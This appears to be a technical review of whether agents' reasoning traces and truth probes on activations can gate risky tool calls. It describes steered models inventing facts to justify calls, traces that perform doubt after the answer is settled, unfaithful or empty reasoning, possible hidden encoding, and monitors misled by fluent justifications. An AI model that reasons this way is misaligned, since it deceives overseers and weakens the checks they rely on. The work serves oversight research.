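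The experiment still doesn't show that the decision was final before the reasoning began. The vector came from activations before the reasoning, but Esakkiraja and colleagues applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it generated its response. It could have changed the reasoning, the final choice or both. With Qwen's reasoning turned off, the same push towards a call flipped 29% of When2Call decisions, compared with 62% with it on. This suggests that the reasoning probably contributed to the effect, or at least gave the vector more text to influence.

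The steered models' text is the bigger problem for a gate. In one case the user typed "play baby Shark", and the only tool was `set_volume`. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. With a vector added to push it towards a call, it again noted that the tool only adjusts the volume, but then concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and made the call. Anyone reading that trace would think the model had reasoned its way to the action, when the added vector had tipped the decision.

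GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 separately sorted the steered responses into six categories. They agreed on the category for 58 of the 62 When2Call requests where steering made Qwen call a tool. In 53 of those 58, Qwen had invented a fact, a default value or an intention of the user's to support the call. In the other five, it had acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds.

Steering away from a call more often produced hesitation. When asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, a steered model questioned whether the tool also needed the state and did not make a call that the probe had rated 99.9% likely. But hesitation didn't always change the action. When asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, a steered model wrote 3.57 times as much as usual, mostly questioning whether the tool accepts states, and then made exactly the same call as before.

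### How early models settle on an answer

Larger models can also know their answer long before their traces show it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B as they answered multiple-choice questions. They estimated the model's current answer at many points in each trace, in three ways:

1. A probe predicted the final answer from the activations so far.
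2. They cut the trace off and made the model answer immediately.
3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer the model had settled on, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, a test that relies mostly on recall, the first two methods could often identify the final answer near the start of the trace, well before the reader of the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three improved at about the same pace. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the recall questions and only 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

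In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on the recall test, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed.

A gate that checks the text for doubt could treat this kind of performance as real uncertainty. Written doubts still carry some information. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations appeared 0.020 times per step in the traces where the probe was confident throughout and 0.045 times per step in the others. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when a model wrote that it was reconsidering and when the probe's prediction shifted.

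Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the commitment point, the place in a trace after which the preferred answer no longer changes. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded the probability *pᵢ* of its preferred answer after sentence *i*. The commitment point is the sentence with the largest increase,

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

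In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model tended to settle in one jump rather than gradually. On four sets of math, logic and science problems, gemma-4-26B often reached the commitment point after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

Scalena and colleagues then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the commitment point and removed the rest of the trace, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after that point, it kept the answer in 95% of runs. With 50% of the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison isn't quite even, because in the second condition the model could still read the correct early part. But the early part clearly affected the answer, and the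 later part mattered much less, even though the model often used it to recheck its result.

If agents work the same way, a gate should give the most weight to premises that appear before the commitment point. A later sentence such as "let me double-check that this is only a cache" would be poor evidence that the agent had reconsidered, unless a tool call followed. The gate could also start its checks at the commitment point, before the trace ends. A probe trained on mathematics problems detected this point within two sentences in 92% of gpt-oss-20b's traces and 98% of Qwen3-14B's, but in only 62% of Gemma's.

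Agents may not work the same way. Scalena and colleagues warn that tasks with tools may have no single commitment point. A tool result can also give the model a fact it couldn't have known when it started writing, which never happens in a quiz.

### When the task needs the reasoning

The best argument for trusting traces is that models sometimes can't do a task without them. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier research found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek-R1's results on the science questions fit this finding. So do the results of Scalena and colleagues, who kept only traces where reasoning clearly improved the answer and found that changing the early part of those traces often changed the outcome.

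Many harmful tool calls don't need much reasoning. Inferring that a directory named "cache" probably contains a cache is more like recall than like solving a graduate-level science problem. The trace may therefore be least informative about the careless assumptions that a belief check should catch.

The newest models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tested this on competition mathematics problems. It expressed the result as a time horizon, based on how long a person would take to solve problems that the model solves half the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the horizon was 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

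OpenAI also measured how much a second model could infer about Astra's behaviour from its traces. In some tests, OpenAI added a hint to the task and asked the second model whether the hint had affected Astra's answer. Astra's traces were less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because they were shorter, often left out the relevant evidence and were more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed once Astra wrote more. It remained in two, one about health queries and one about destructive actions. In both, the change OpenAI introduced shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the traces seemed unrelated to it.

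Even when a provider shares some of the reasoning, a customer's gate may get little of it. During the institute's tests, users of Astra could see only summaries of its reasoning, and on long simulated cyberattacks up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

Other developers' results are harder to compare. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

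- The model may justify an answer it had already reached. Researchers can add a cue that changes the answer and see whether the trace mentions it.
- The model may need the extra computation that writing gives it, while the words don't reflect that computation. Researchers can alter or remove parts of the trace and see whether performance drops.
- The model may hide information in its choice of words. Researchers can paraphrase the trace and see whether performance drops.

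Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports a full set of these tests. Anthropic's recent reports consistently show some unfaithful reasoning, although its more powerful models have been improving. Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still finds the model's reasoning traces legible and informative. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides information in the wording of its reasoning.

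An agent's written reasoning can be worth reading even when it is flawed. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

### Checking a claim that may not have caused the action

A gate can sometimes catch a mistake without determining why the agent acted. If the agent in the invented example wrote that the directory contained only caches when it contained someone's experiment, the deletion would be a mistake whatever had caused it. The gate can use the unsupported claim to decide what to check, and looking inside a directory takes little effort.

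The steering experiment gives some support for this use of traces. In most of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen on When2Call, the model invented something to justify the call. A checker that compared the traces with the user's request and the tool descriptions could have flagged many of these inventions, even though none of them was the original cause of the call. It is uncertain whether mistakes made without steering leave the same kind of evidence.

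The absence of flagged claims is much weaker evidence than their presence. An empty trace has no claims to flag, and Astra produces more empty traces than its predecessor did. A fluent justification can also make a monitor more lenient. Davies and Bearman note that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to deceive it. Anthropic hides the agent's reasoning from the classifier in its own gate.

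A fixed list of conditions for each kind of action, as in *Hallucination as Exploit*, would reduce this problem. The gate would check what the directory contained even if the trace never mentioned it.

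## How does a probe read truth from a model's activations?

An agent computes activations for every token it reads or writes, even when it leaves its reasoning trace empty. If those activations encode whether a premise is true, a probe might recover that information even when the agent has written nothing about the premise. Most of the research starts with a much simpler case, in which a model reads one factual sentence.

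### From a statement to a score

A model given the statement "The city of Paris is in France" splits it into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to that vector. LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from 2023, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. To train a probe, a researcher picks one layer and one token, runs many statements through the model, and records the token's vector *h* at that layer for each statement.

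A probe usually reads the activations at the last token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) explains that in these models a token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole statement.

A linear probe then computes a score:

s = w · h + b

Here w is a direction in activation space and b shifts the scores so that zero is the cut-off. If true statements score high along w and false ones score low, w is a truth direction. The simplest way to find one is to average the vectors of the true statements (μ⁺), average those of the false ones (μ⁻), and subtract:

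θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This is the same calculation that Esakkiraja and colleagues used to make their steering vectors.

For example, suppose each statement has two numbers instead of 4,096, and the true statements average (2, 1) while the false ones average (0, 1). The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0), and their midpoint is (1, 1). If a new statement has the vector (1.6, 3), subtracting the midpoint leaves (0.6, 2), and the score is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 2 = 1.2. The score is above zero, so the probe classifies the statement as true. The second number doesn't affect the score because it is 1 in both averages.

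But ignoring the second number can be a mistake. Suppose it measures something unrelated to truth, such as how formal the sentence is, and that within each group the first number rises by 0.8 on average for each unit increase in the second. A typical false statement with a second number of 3 would then have a first number of 1.6, the same as the new statement, while a typical true one would have 3.6. So the new statement is probably false, even though the plain difference of means labels it true.

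The standard correction is to multiply by the inverse of Σ, a matrix that records how the numbers vary together within each group:

w = Σ⁻¹θ

If both numbers have a variance of 1 within each group, the corrected direction is about (5.6, −4.4), and the new statement scores −5.6.

The correction can matter a great deal in real models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. The plain difference of means had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89, while the best corrected directions reached 0.96 to 0.98. (With fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, so they added a constant to its diagonal.)

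But Σ describes the statements the probe was trained on. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) applies the correction only to test statements from the same dataset and uses the plain difference elsewhere. An agent's transcript differs a lot from a list of facts about cities, so a gate may not get the full benefit of the correction.

Logistic regression, another common method, finds w by trial and adjustment. It converts each score into a probability,

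p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ),

and changes w and b until the known labels are as probable as possible. The penalty is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one, so confident errors cost the most. Giving a false statement a probability of 0.99 costs 4.6, compared with 0.9 for a probability of 0.6. With unlimited data, and if true and false statements vary in the same way, logistic regression arrives at the same direction as the corrected difference of means, as Marks and Tegmark prove.

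### Training a probe without labels

All of these methods need someone to label statements as true or false, which is a problem if people don't know the answer or get it wrong. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

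1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply learn to detect which word the text ends with.
4. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, by minimising the average of

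(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, grows as the probabilities that "Yes" and "No" are true move away from adding up to 1. If "Yes" has a 90% chance of being true, "No" should have a 10% chance. A probe could minimize this term alone by answering 0.5 to everything, which would make it useless. The second term, the confidence loss, prevents that by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. It would not be enough alone either, because a probe could minimize it by calling every text false.

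| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To answer a new question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row that gives 0.85 for "Yes".

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the better accuracy, although they also describe a way to choose between them without labels. More seriously, truth isn't the only property that differs between the two texts of a pair. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that, once the "Yes"/"No" difference is removed, the most prominent remaining feature may not be the model's knowledge. A supervised probe can also pick up the wrong feature, but its designer can choose training examples in which that feature isn't correlated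 with truth.

### What the first truth probes found

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) were among the first to test whether a model's activations reveal the truth of a statement. For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, they collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning facts about one subject. With the best of five layers, the probe was right 71% of the time on OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLaMA-2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. OPT itself was right only about 54% of the time when given a few labelled examples and asked directly.

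OPT was a weak model that could hardly answer such questions, so that comparison probably reflects OPT's limits more than the limits of asking a model directly. When Azaria and Mitchell had OPT write 245 factual sentences, the probe classified 64% correctly. GPT-4 classified 84% correctly when asked about the same sentences. Azaria and Mitchell also did not test causation by altering the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

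Burns and colleagues trained their probes without labels on ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging film reviews and answering reading questions, using six models that are now very old. Excluding one model that had been trained on much of the test material, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%.

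In their most interesting test, Burns and colleagues tried to make a model say something other than what it knew. They put wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping the model would imitate the wrong answers. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the unusual format may have caused the drop rather than the false answers. This weakens the evidence that the probe read knowledge that the model's answers hid. The test changed the prompt, and they didn't intervene on the activations either.

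Marks and Tegmark tested three sizes of LLaMA-2 on very simple statements, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They first looked for where the model stores whether a statement is true. They ran the model on the true version, with Toronto in place of Chicago, and copied the activations into its run on the false one, one token and layer at a time. Copying the activations over the end of the statement, including the full stop, moved the model's answer towards "TRUE".

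Probes trained at that position on one subject also worked on quite different ones. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Earlier probes had failed on statements containing "not", so Marks and Tegmark also trained on statements together with their negations or opposites, which helped.

For the causal test, they gave the model a Spanish statement to label "TRUE" or "FALSE" and added the truth direction to its activations if the statement was false, or subtracted it if the statement was true. On their scale, 0 means that nothing changed and 1 means that the model labelled a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as a genuinely true one, or the reverse. These are the results for directions trained on statements about cities and their negations:

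| Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

All three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference of means had a far larger effect on the 13B model's answers.

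Some of the effect may come from plausibility, because the probability of these Spanish statements correlates with their truth at 0.95. As a control, they also trained a direction on text that was neither true nor false, using only whether its last word was likely or unlikely. This direction, when found by difference of means, still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. Plausibility can't explain everything, because probes trained on likely text did worse than chance on datasets where the true statements were the improbable ones.

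### Why models would encode truth at all

Language models learn to predict text, and plenty of text is false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that tracking truth helps a model predict text because false statements tend to appear together. If a page has just called the moon landing a hoax, its next claim is more likely to be false too. They found some support for this in a collection of news articles, where about 2.1% of the events mentioned had definitely not happened. Two mentions from the same article both referred to such events about twice as often as expected by chance.

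To see whether this is enough to produce a truth direction, they trained a tiny model on sequences of two facts, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both answers were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that notices whether the first answer is right can predict the second one better. With many possible answers, its average loss on the second answer falls by

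H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which is largest when half the sequences are true. At ρ = 0.99 the gain is only about 0.08 bits, but the model still learned the distinction.

The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training data, but a linear probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches. When the training data had no false sequences, the separation never appeared.

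Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how the separation arises in a simplified, one-layer model. When the model reads "Paris", the layer adds a vector for the memorised answer and subtracts one for the answer in the text. If the two match, they cancel, leaving a shorter vector than if they differ. Layer normalisation then rescales all vectors to the same length, which enlarges whatever else is in the short one. As a result, the model predicts the second fact more confidently after a true statement than after a false one. The rescaling also puts true and false cases on opposite sides of a plane, so a linear probe can tell them apart.

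Ravfogel and colleagues don't think large models, which are much more complicated, use exactly this mechanism. But Llama-3-8B behaved as the hypothesis predicts. Putting two false sentences before a fact, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable. Adding the difference between the true and false averages to the activations at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again.

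In the tiny model, a statement is "true" if it matches what usually appears in the training data. This matters for a gate because no training data shows which environments use PocketOS's volume, so an agent would have to work that out from its transcript. The account explains why a model might mark "The capital of France is Rome" as false, but it doesn't establish whether the same direction would mark a false statement about a particular company's servers.

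### From a statement to a tool call

A truth probe works only on statements that can be true or false. A request to delete a volume isn't true or false, so the gate has to write out the action's premises as statements, such as "Only the staging environment uses this volume."

The probe then needs activations to read. One option is to copy the agent's context, add the statement at the end, run the model on the copy and read the activation vector at the full stop. The gate can then discard the copy, so the agent never sees the statement. This works for any premise, including one the agent never mentioned. But like a direct question, the inserted statement may create the belief that the probe then reads. The model may also form no judgement about whether the statement is true. Burns and colleagues note that their method works only if the model actively evaluates whether its input is true, and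 it isn't clear when models do that.

The gate could also insert several competing statements and compare their truth scores. *LUMOS* (2026) does this for multiple-choice questions, adding each option to the question and choosing the one with the highest score. For example, a gate could compare "Only staging uses this volume" with "Staging and production both use this volume". Anything in the transcript that raises or lowers all the scores equally would cancel out in the comparison.

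The other option is to read the tokens that the agent produced itself, such as the volume's name in the tool call. This adds no new text, so it can't create a belief. But the probe then has no statement to evaluate, so it has to be trained for one particular premise. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, an agent moves around a grid with a key and a door, and separate probes predict its position, whether it has the key and the state of the door. That is manageable in a small game, but a coding agent's premises are far more varied, so one would probably need probes for a few common and dangerous ones, such as "this is a test environment".

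With either option, the vector contains information about more than the premise. Azaria and Mitchell recorded activations for each sentence separately, and they warn that in longer texts the activations can mix information from true and false statements. They suggest subtracting the vector recorded after the previous statement and training the probe on such differences, but didn't test this. An agent's context may hold hundreds of tool results before the premise, which would make the mixing considerably worse.

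The designer also has to choose a layer and a token:

- Middle layers often work best. Sadeghi and Becker read a layer about 44% of the way through each model, and it was almost as good as the best of the ten depths they tried.
- The full stop can be a better place to read than the last word. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether they were true or not.
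- Averaging over all the tokens can work too. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) settled on this for Llama-3.3-70B, with logistic regression at layer 33, after comparing how well different layers carried over between subjects.
- A probe can learn which tokens deserve the most weight, as one of those in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

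The choice of token may not matter much for short answers, since *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found similar trends at three positions. A tool call has no full stop and no obvious last word of the premise, so a designer would have to compare positions on real calls, using examples that appear in neither the training set nor the final test.

Finally, the gate needs a threshold. A probe's output may look like a probability without being one. In the two-dimensional example, the score of 1.2 would convert to a probability of 0.77, but doubling the length of the direction would raise it to 0.92 without adding any information. Designers can correct this by fitting a curve that maps scores to observed frequencies, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) does for one of its probes. The curve is reliable only for data similar to the data used to fit it. When Azaria and Mitchell moved from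 their prepared statements to sentences that OPT had written, the best threshold rose from the usual 0.5 to about 0.88. Using the higher threshold improved accuracy from 64% to 71%.

High stakes make this much harder. If a deletion requires 99.9% confidence, the designer has to show that fewer than one in a thousand of the premises above the threshold are false. Establishing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 labelled premises above the threshold, even if none of them is false. The premises would have to come from the agent's real work, because a probe's accuracy on facts about cities is little evidence of its accuracy on facts about the agent's servers.

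### Does the model use what the probe reads?

High accuracy shows that a probe can decode a statement's truth from the activations, but the model may not use that information for anything.

A probe may score well because it has memorised which words go with which label, since it has thousands of numbers to draw on. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard of training the same probe on random labels to see how well it does. Azaria and Mitchell ran a similar check. Their probe reached 86.4% accuracy on its training data with the real labels and 62.5% with shuffled ones, so it had found some real structure, though it could also memorise a little.

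A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* that a common type of simple network can treat two groups of inputs differently only if their activations are linearly separable at some layer. But the network may still treat separable groups the same, because a later layer can map both to the same output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found something similar in image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the tokens for the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though a probe could recover little about the count.

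Models seem to use part of what a truth probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers about factual statements and applied a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's direction from one layer changed 18% of the model's "True" or "False" answers, compared with 1% for removing random components. The other answers may have stayed the same because the model had the same information elsewhere, or because the change to the activations was too small to alter them.

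They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a large set of recurring components, to find out which parts of the direction mattered. Removing the 16 components most closely aligned with the probe changed about 7% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly both for the probe and for their influence on the model's output changed 12%, and a larger set of 54 changed 27%. So a designer can't tell from the probe's weights alone which parts the model relies on. (These results come from one layer of one model.)

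The direction that best detects truth may also be a poor guide to what drives the model's answer. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests on truthfulness, pushing activations along the most accurate probe direction moved the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as pushing along the plain difference of means, when both pushes disturbed unrelated text equally. This fits the two-dimensional example, where the corrected direction leans away from the difference of means to cancel out a distraction. That correction helps the probe but has no effect on the model's representation of truth.

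A low truth score can justify blocking a tool call even if the agent was acting on something else, as can an unsupported claim in a reasoning trace. A high score is harder to rely on, because the agent might be acting on a different belief that is false. The causal tests on truth directions don't show how often that happens, because they measured how a model labels or completes a sentence, not whether an agent goes ahead with a tool call.

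## Why do truth probes fail outside the data they were trained on?

A truth probe can be almost perfect on statements like those it was trained on and worse than guessing on others. A gate's designer therefore needs to know which differences between the training statements and an agent's premises make the probe less accurate. Researchers have found several, and some can be at least partly corrected.

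### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and tested them on negated statements. For example, they changed "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which changes the correct label from true to false. The ranges below cover probes at three late layers of the model.

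| Training statements | Test statements | Science facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other subjects, no added negations | Affirmative | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Other subjects, no added negations | Negated | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| All subjects, plus negations from the other test subject | Negated | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so most of the probes in the middle row were wrong more often than right. The probes in the last row did little better than guessing, even though their training data included the affirmative version of every test statement and hundreds of negations about the other subject. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

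Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann gave it pairs made of a statement and its negation. At the last layer, its loss was very low (0.009), but its accuracy was only 55% because it had learned to detect negation. Its average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one, although about half of each group was true. Subtracting each group's average should have prevented this, but it didn't.

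*Truth is Universal*, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, offers an explanation for the failure on negated statements. The paper found that models such as LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B separate true from false along two directions. One is a general truth direction that works for any statement. The other depends on the statement's polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated). True affirmative statements lie one way along it, and true negated statements lie the opposite way.

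A small example shows how this can reverse a probe's answers. Suppose a layer has only two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 2 for true affirmative and false negated statements, and −2 for the rest. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements has the direction (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). If the training data also includes negated statements, the second number averages out and the direction is (2, 0).

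| Statement | Activations | Score, affirmative training | Score, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. More generally, if the first number has size *g* and the second has size *p*, this probe gives a true negated statement a score of 2*g*² − 2*p*². A true statement should have a positive score, which happens here only when *g* is larger than *p*.

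To fix this, Bürger and colleagues train on both kinds of statement and estimate the two directions separately. *Truth is Universal* reports that the resulting classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements. It also detected lies that a model told in 52 role-play scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. In an online discussion of the paper, Bürger accepted that the general direction might still be a combination of other features, which could stop occurring together in untested data. He also listed longer contexts as future work, which matters for agents because their contexts are very long.

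How well a probe generalizes also depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* repeated the negation test on models ranging from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, training probes on affirmative statements and testing them on negations of the same facts. The more capable models had more consistent truth directions. Levinstein and Herrmann's result may therefore be partly due to their use of an early model.

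### The layer the probe reads

The relative size of the two directions also changes between layers of a single model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (April 2026) trained a separate linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had nearly perfect AUROCs on new statements of the same kind. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs close to 0, which means they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both kinds of statement.

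The study measured how much of the difference between true and false statements each of Bürger and colleagues' directions accounted for:

| Layer | Polarity-dependent direction | General truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | smaller and shrinking | larger |

The figures for layer 7 are close to those in the small example, where *p* is twice *g* and so accounts for four times as much variance. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, where *p* and *g* are equal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* therefore treats their two-dimensional picture as a description of a model partway through its processing, rather than of how models represent truth in general.

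A designer who tested only on affirmative statements would see no reason to prefer layer 20 to layer 6. But choosing a later layer doesn't fully fix the problem, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed at layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model.

An AUROC of 0 means that the score still separates true statements from false ones, so reversing it would recover the information. But the gate would have to detect when to reverse it. That is easy for a sentence containing "not", but "the directory is unused" and "only staging uses this volume" are also negative claims, and a designer can't assume that a model handles them in the same way. It is often simpler for the gate to test the opposite claim, by checking that "production uses this volume" scores low rather than that "no other environment uses this volume" scores high.

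### Statements the model has to work out

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* also made the statements harder in small steps. All the facts concerned which country a city is in, so the harder statements needed more processing but no new knowledge. At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts also worked on negations and on two facts joined by "and", but it did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

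Training on a slightly easier counting task didn't help. Probes trained on lists of two cities were almost perfect on such lists, but their AUROC was 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the five-city lists themselves reached 0.82, so the model's activations carried some information about the answer. Accuracy dropped with just three cities in the list. With two cities, the model can check each one without counting, which probably explains why those statements behaved like simple facts.

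Arithmetic probes failed in a similar way. True and false sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", separated well at layer 25, but probes trained on two operations had AUROCs below 0.65 on three. The same limit appeared in all four models tested, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters. The study didn't check whether the models could answer these questions themselves, so some of the failures may be cases where a small model didn't know the answer. Longer statements were also harder, and length alone could have caused some of the failures.

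A probe may fail because the model hasn't computed the answer yet. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Ministral 3 8B logical expressions with 31 operations. The model got 59% right when it had to answer at once and 99% when it wrote out the steps. As it wrote out each step, the activations for "true" and "false" results separated most clearly just before the model stated the result, and again when a later step used it. In between, the separation faded, although a trained probe could still read the result.

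If a gate adds a premise to a copy of the transcript and reads the activations at the full stop, the model can't write out any reasoning before the reading. It may not need to if the premise follows from one line of a tool's output. If the premise depends on comparing four configuration files, the model may need to reason in writing first, and the gate can then read that reasoning as well as the activations.

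### The words around the statement

Adding an instruction can also move the truth direction. When *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found with bare statements in the early and middle layers. Probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy sharply at some layers when tested with the instruction. The final "Answer:" seems surprisingly important, because without it the directions stayed close to the originals. Replacing the question with a meaningless phrase, "Green table running bright", but keeping "Answer:" still shifted the directions somewhat.

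Asking the model for a judgement also helped probes transfer. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic did poorly on simple facts when the statements stood alone, but averaged an AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt included the instructions. Different wordings of the instruction also produced similar directions. Perhaps the model evaluates statements more consistently when the prompt asks it to, which would fit Burns and colleagues' warning that their method depends on the model actively evaluating them. The instruction didn't fix the failures on the counting tasks. The practical lesson for a gate is to fix the exact text around the premise before training the probe and keep it unchanged.

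### From one kind of task to another

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect errors in a model's own answers, whereas the studies discussed so far had models read statements that someone else wrote. The paper covers ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

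Their probes worked best at the token that contains the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, probing that token instead of the last one raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. For an agent, the nearest equivalent might be the volume's name in the deletion request.

These probes failed to carry over to most other datasets. They transferred between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts, but elsewhere they did no better than scores computed from the model's output probabilities, which need no training. Orgad and colleagues took this as evidence that models encode several distinct notions of truth, and advise caution in deploying such detectors. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, go further and describe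 the truth directions for different tasks as orthogonal (at right angles). If they were exactly orthogonal, a probe trained on one task would be no use on another, because moving along the second task's truth direction wouldn't change the first probe's score.

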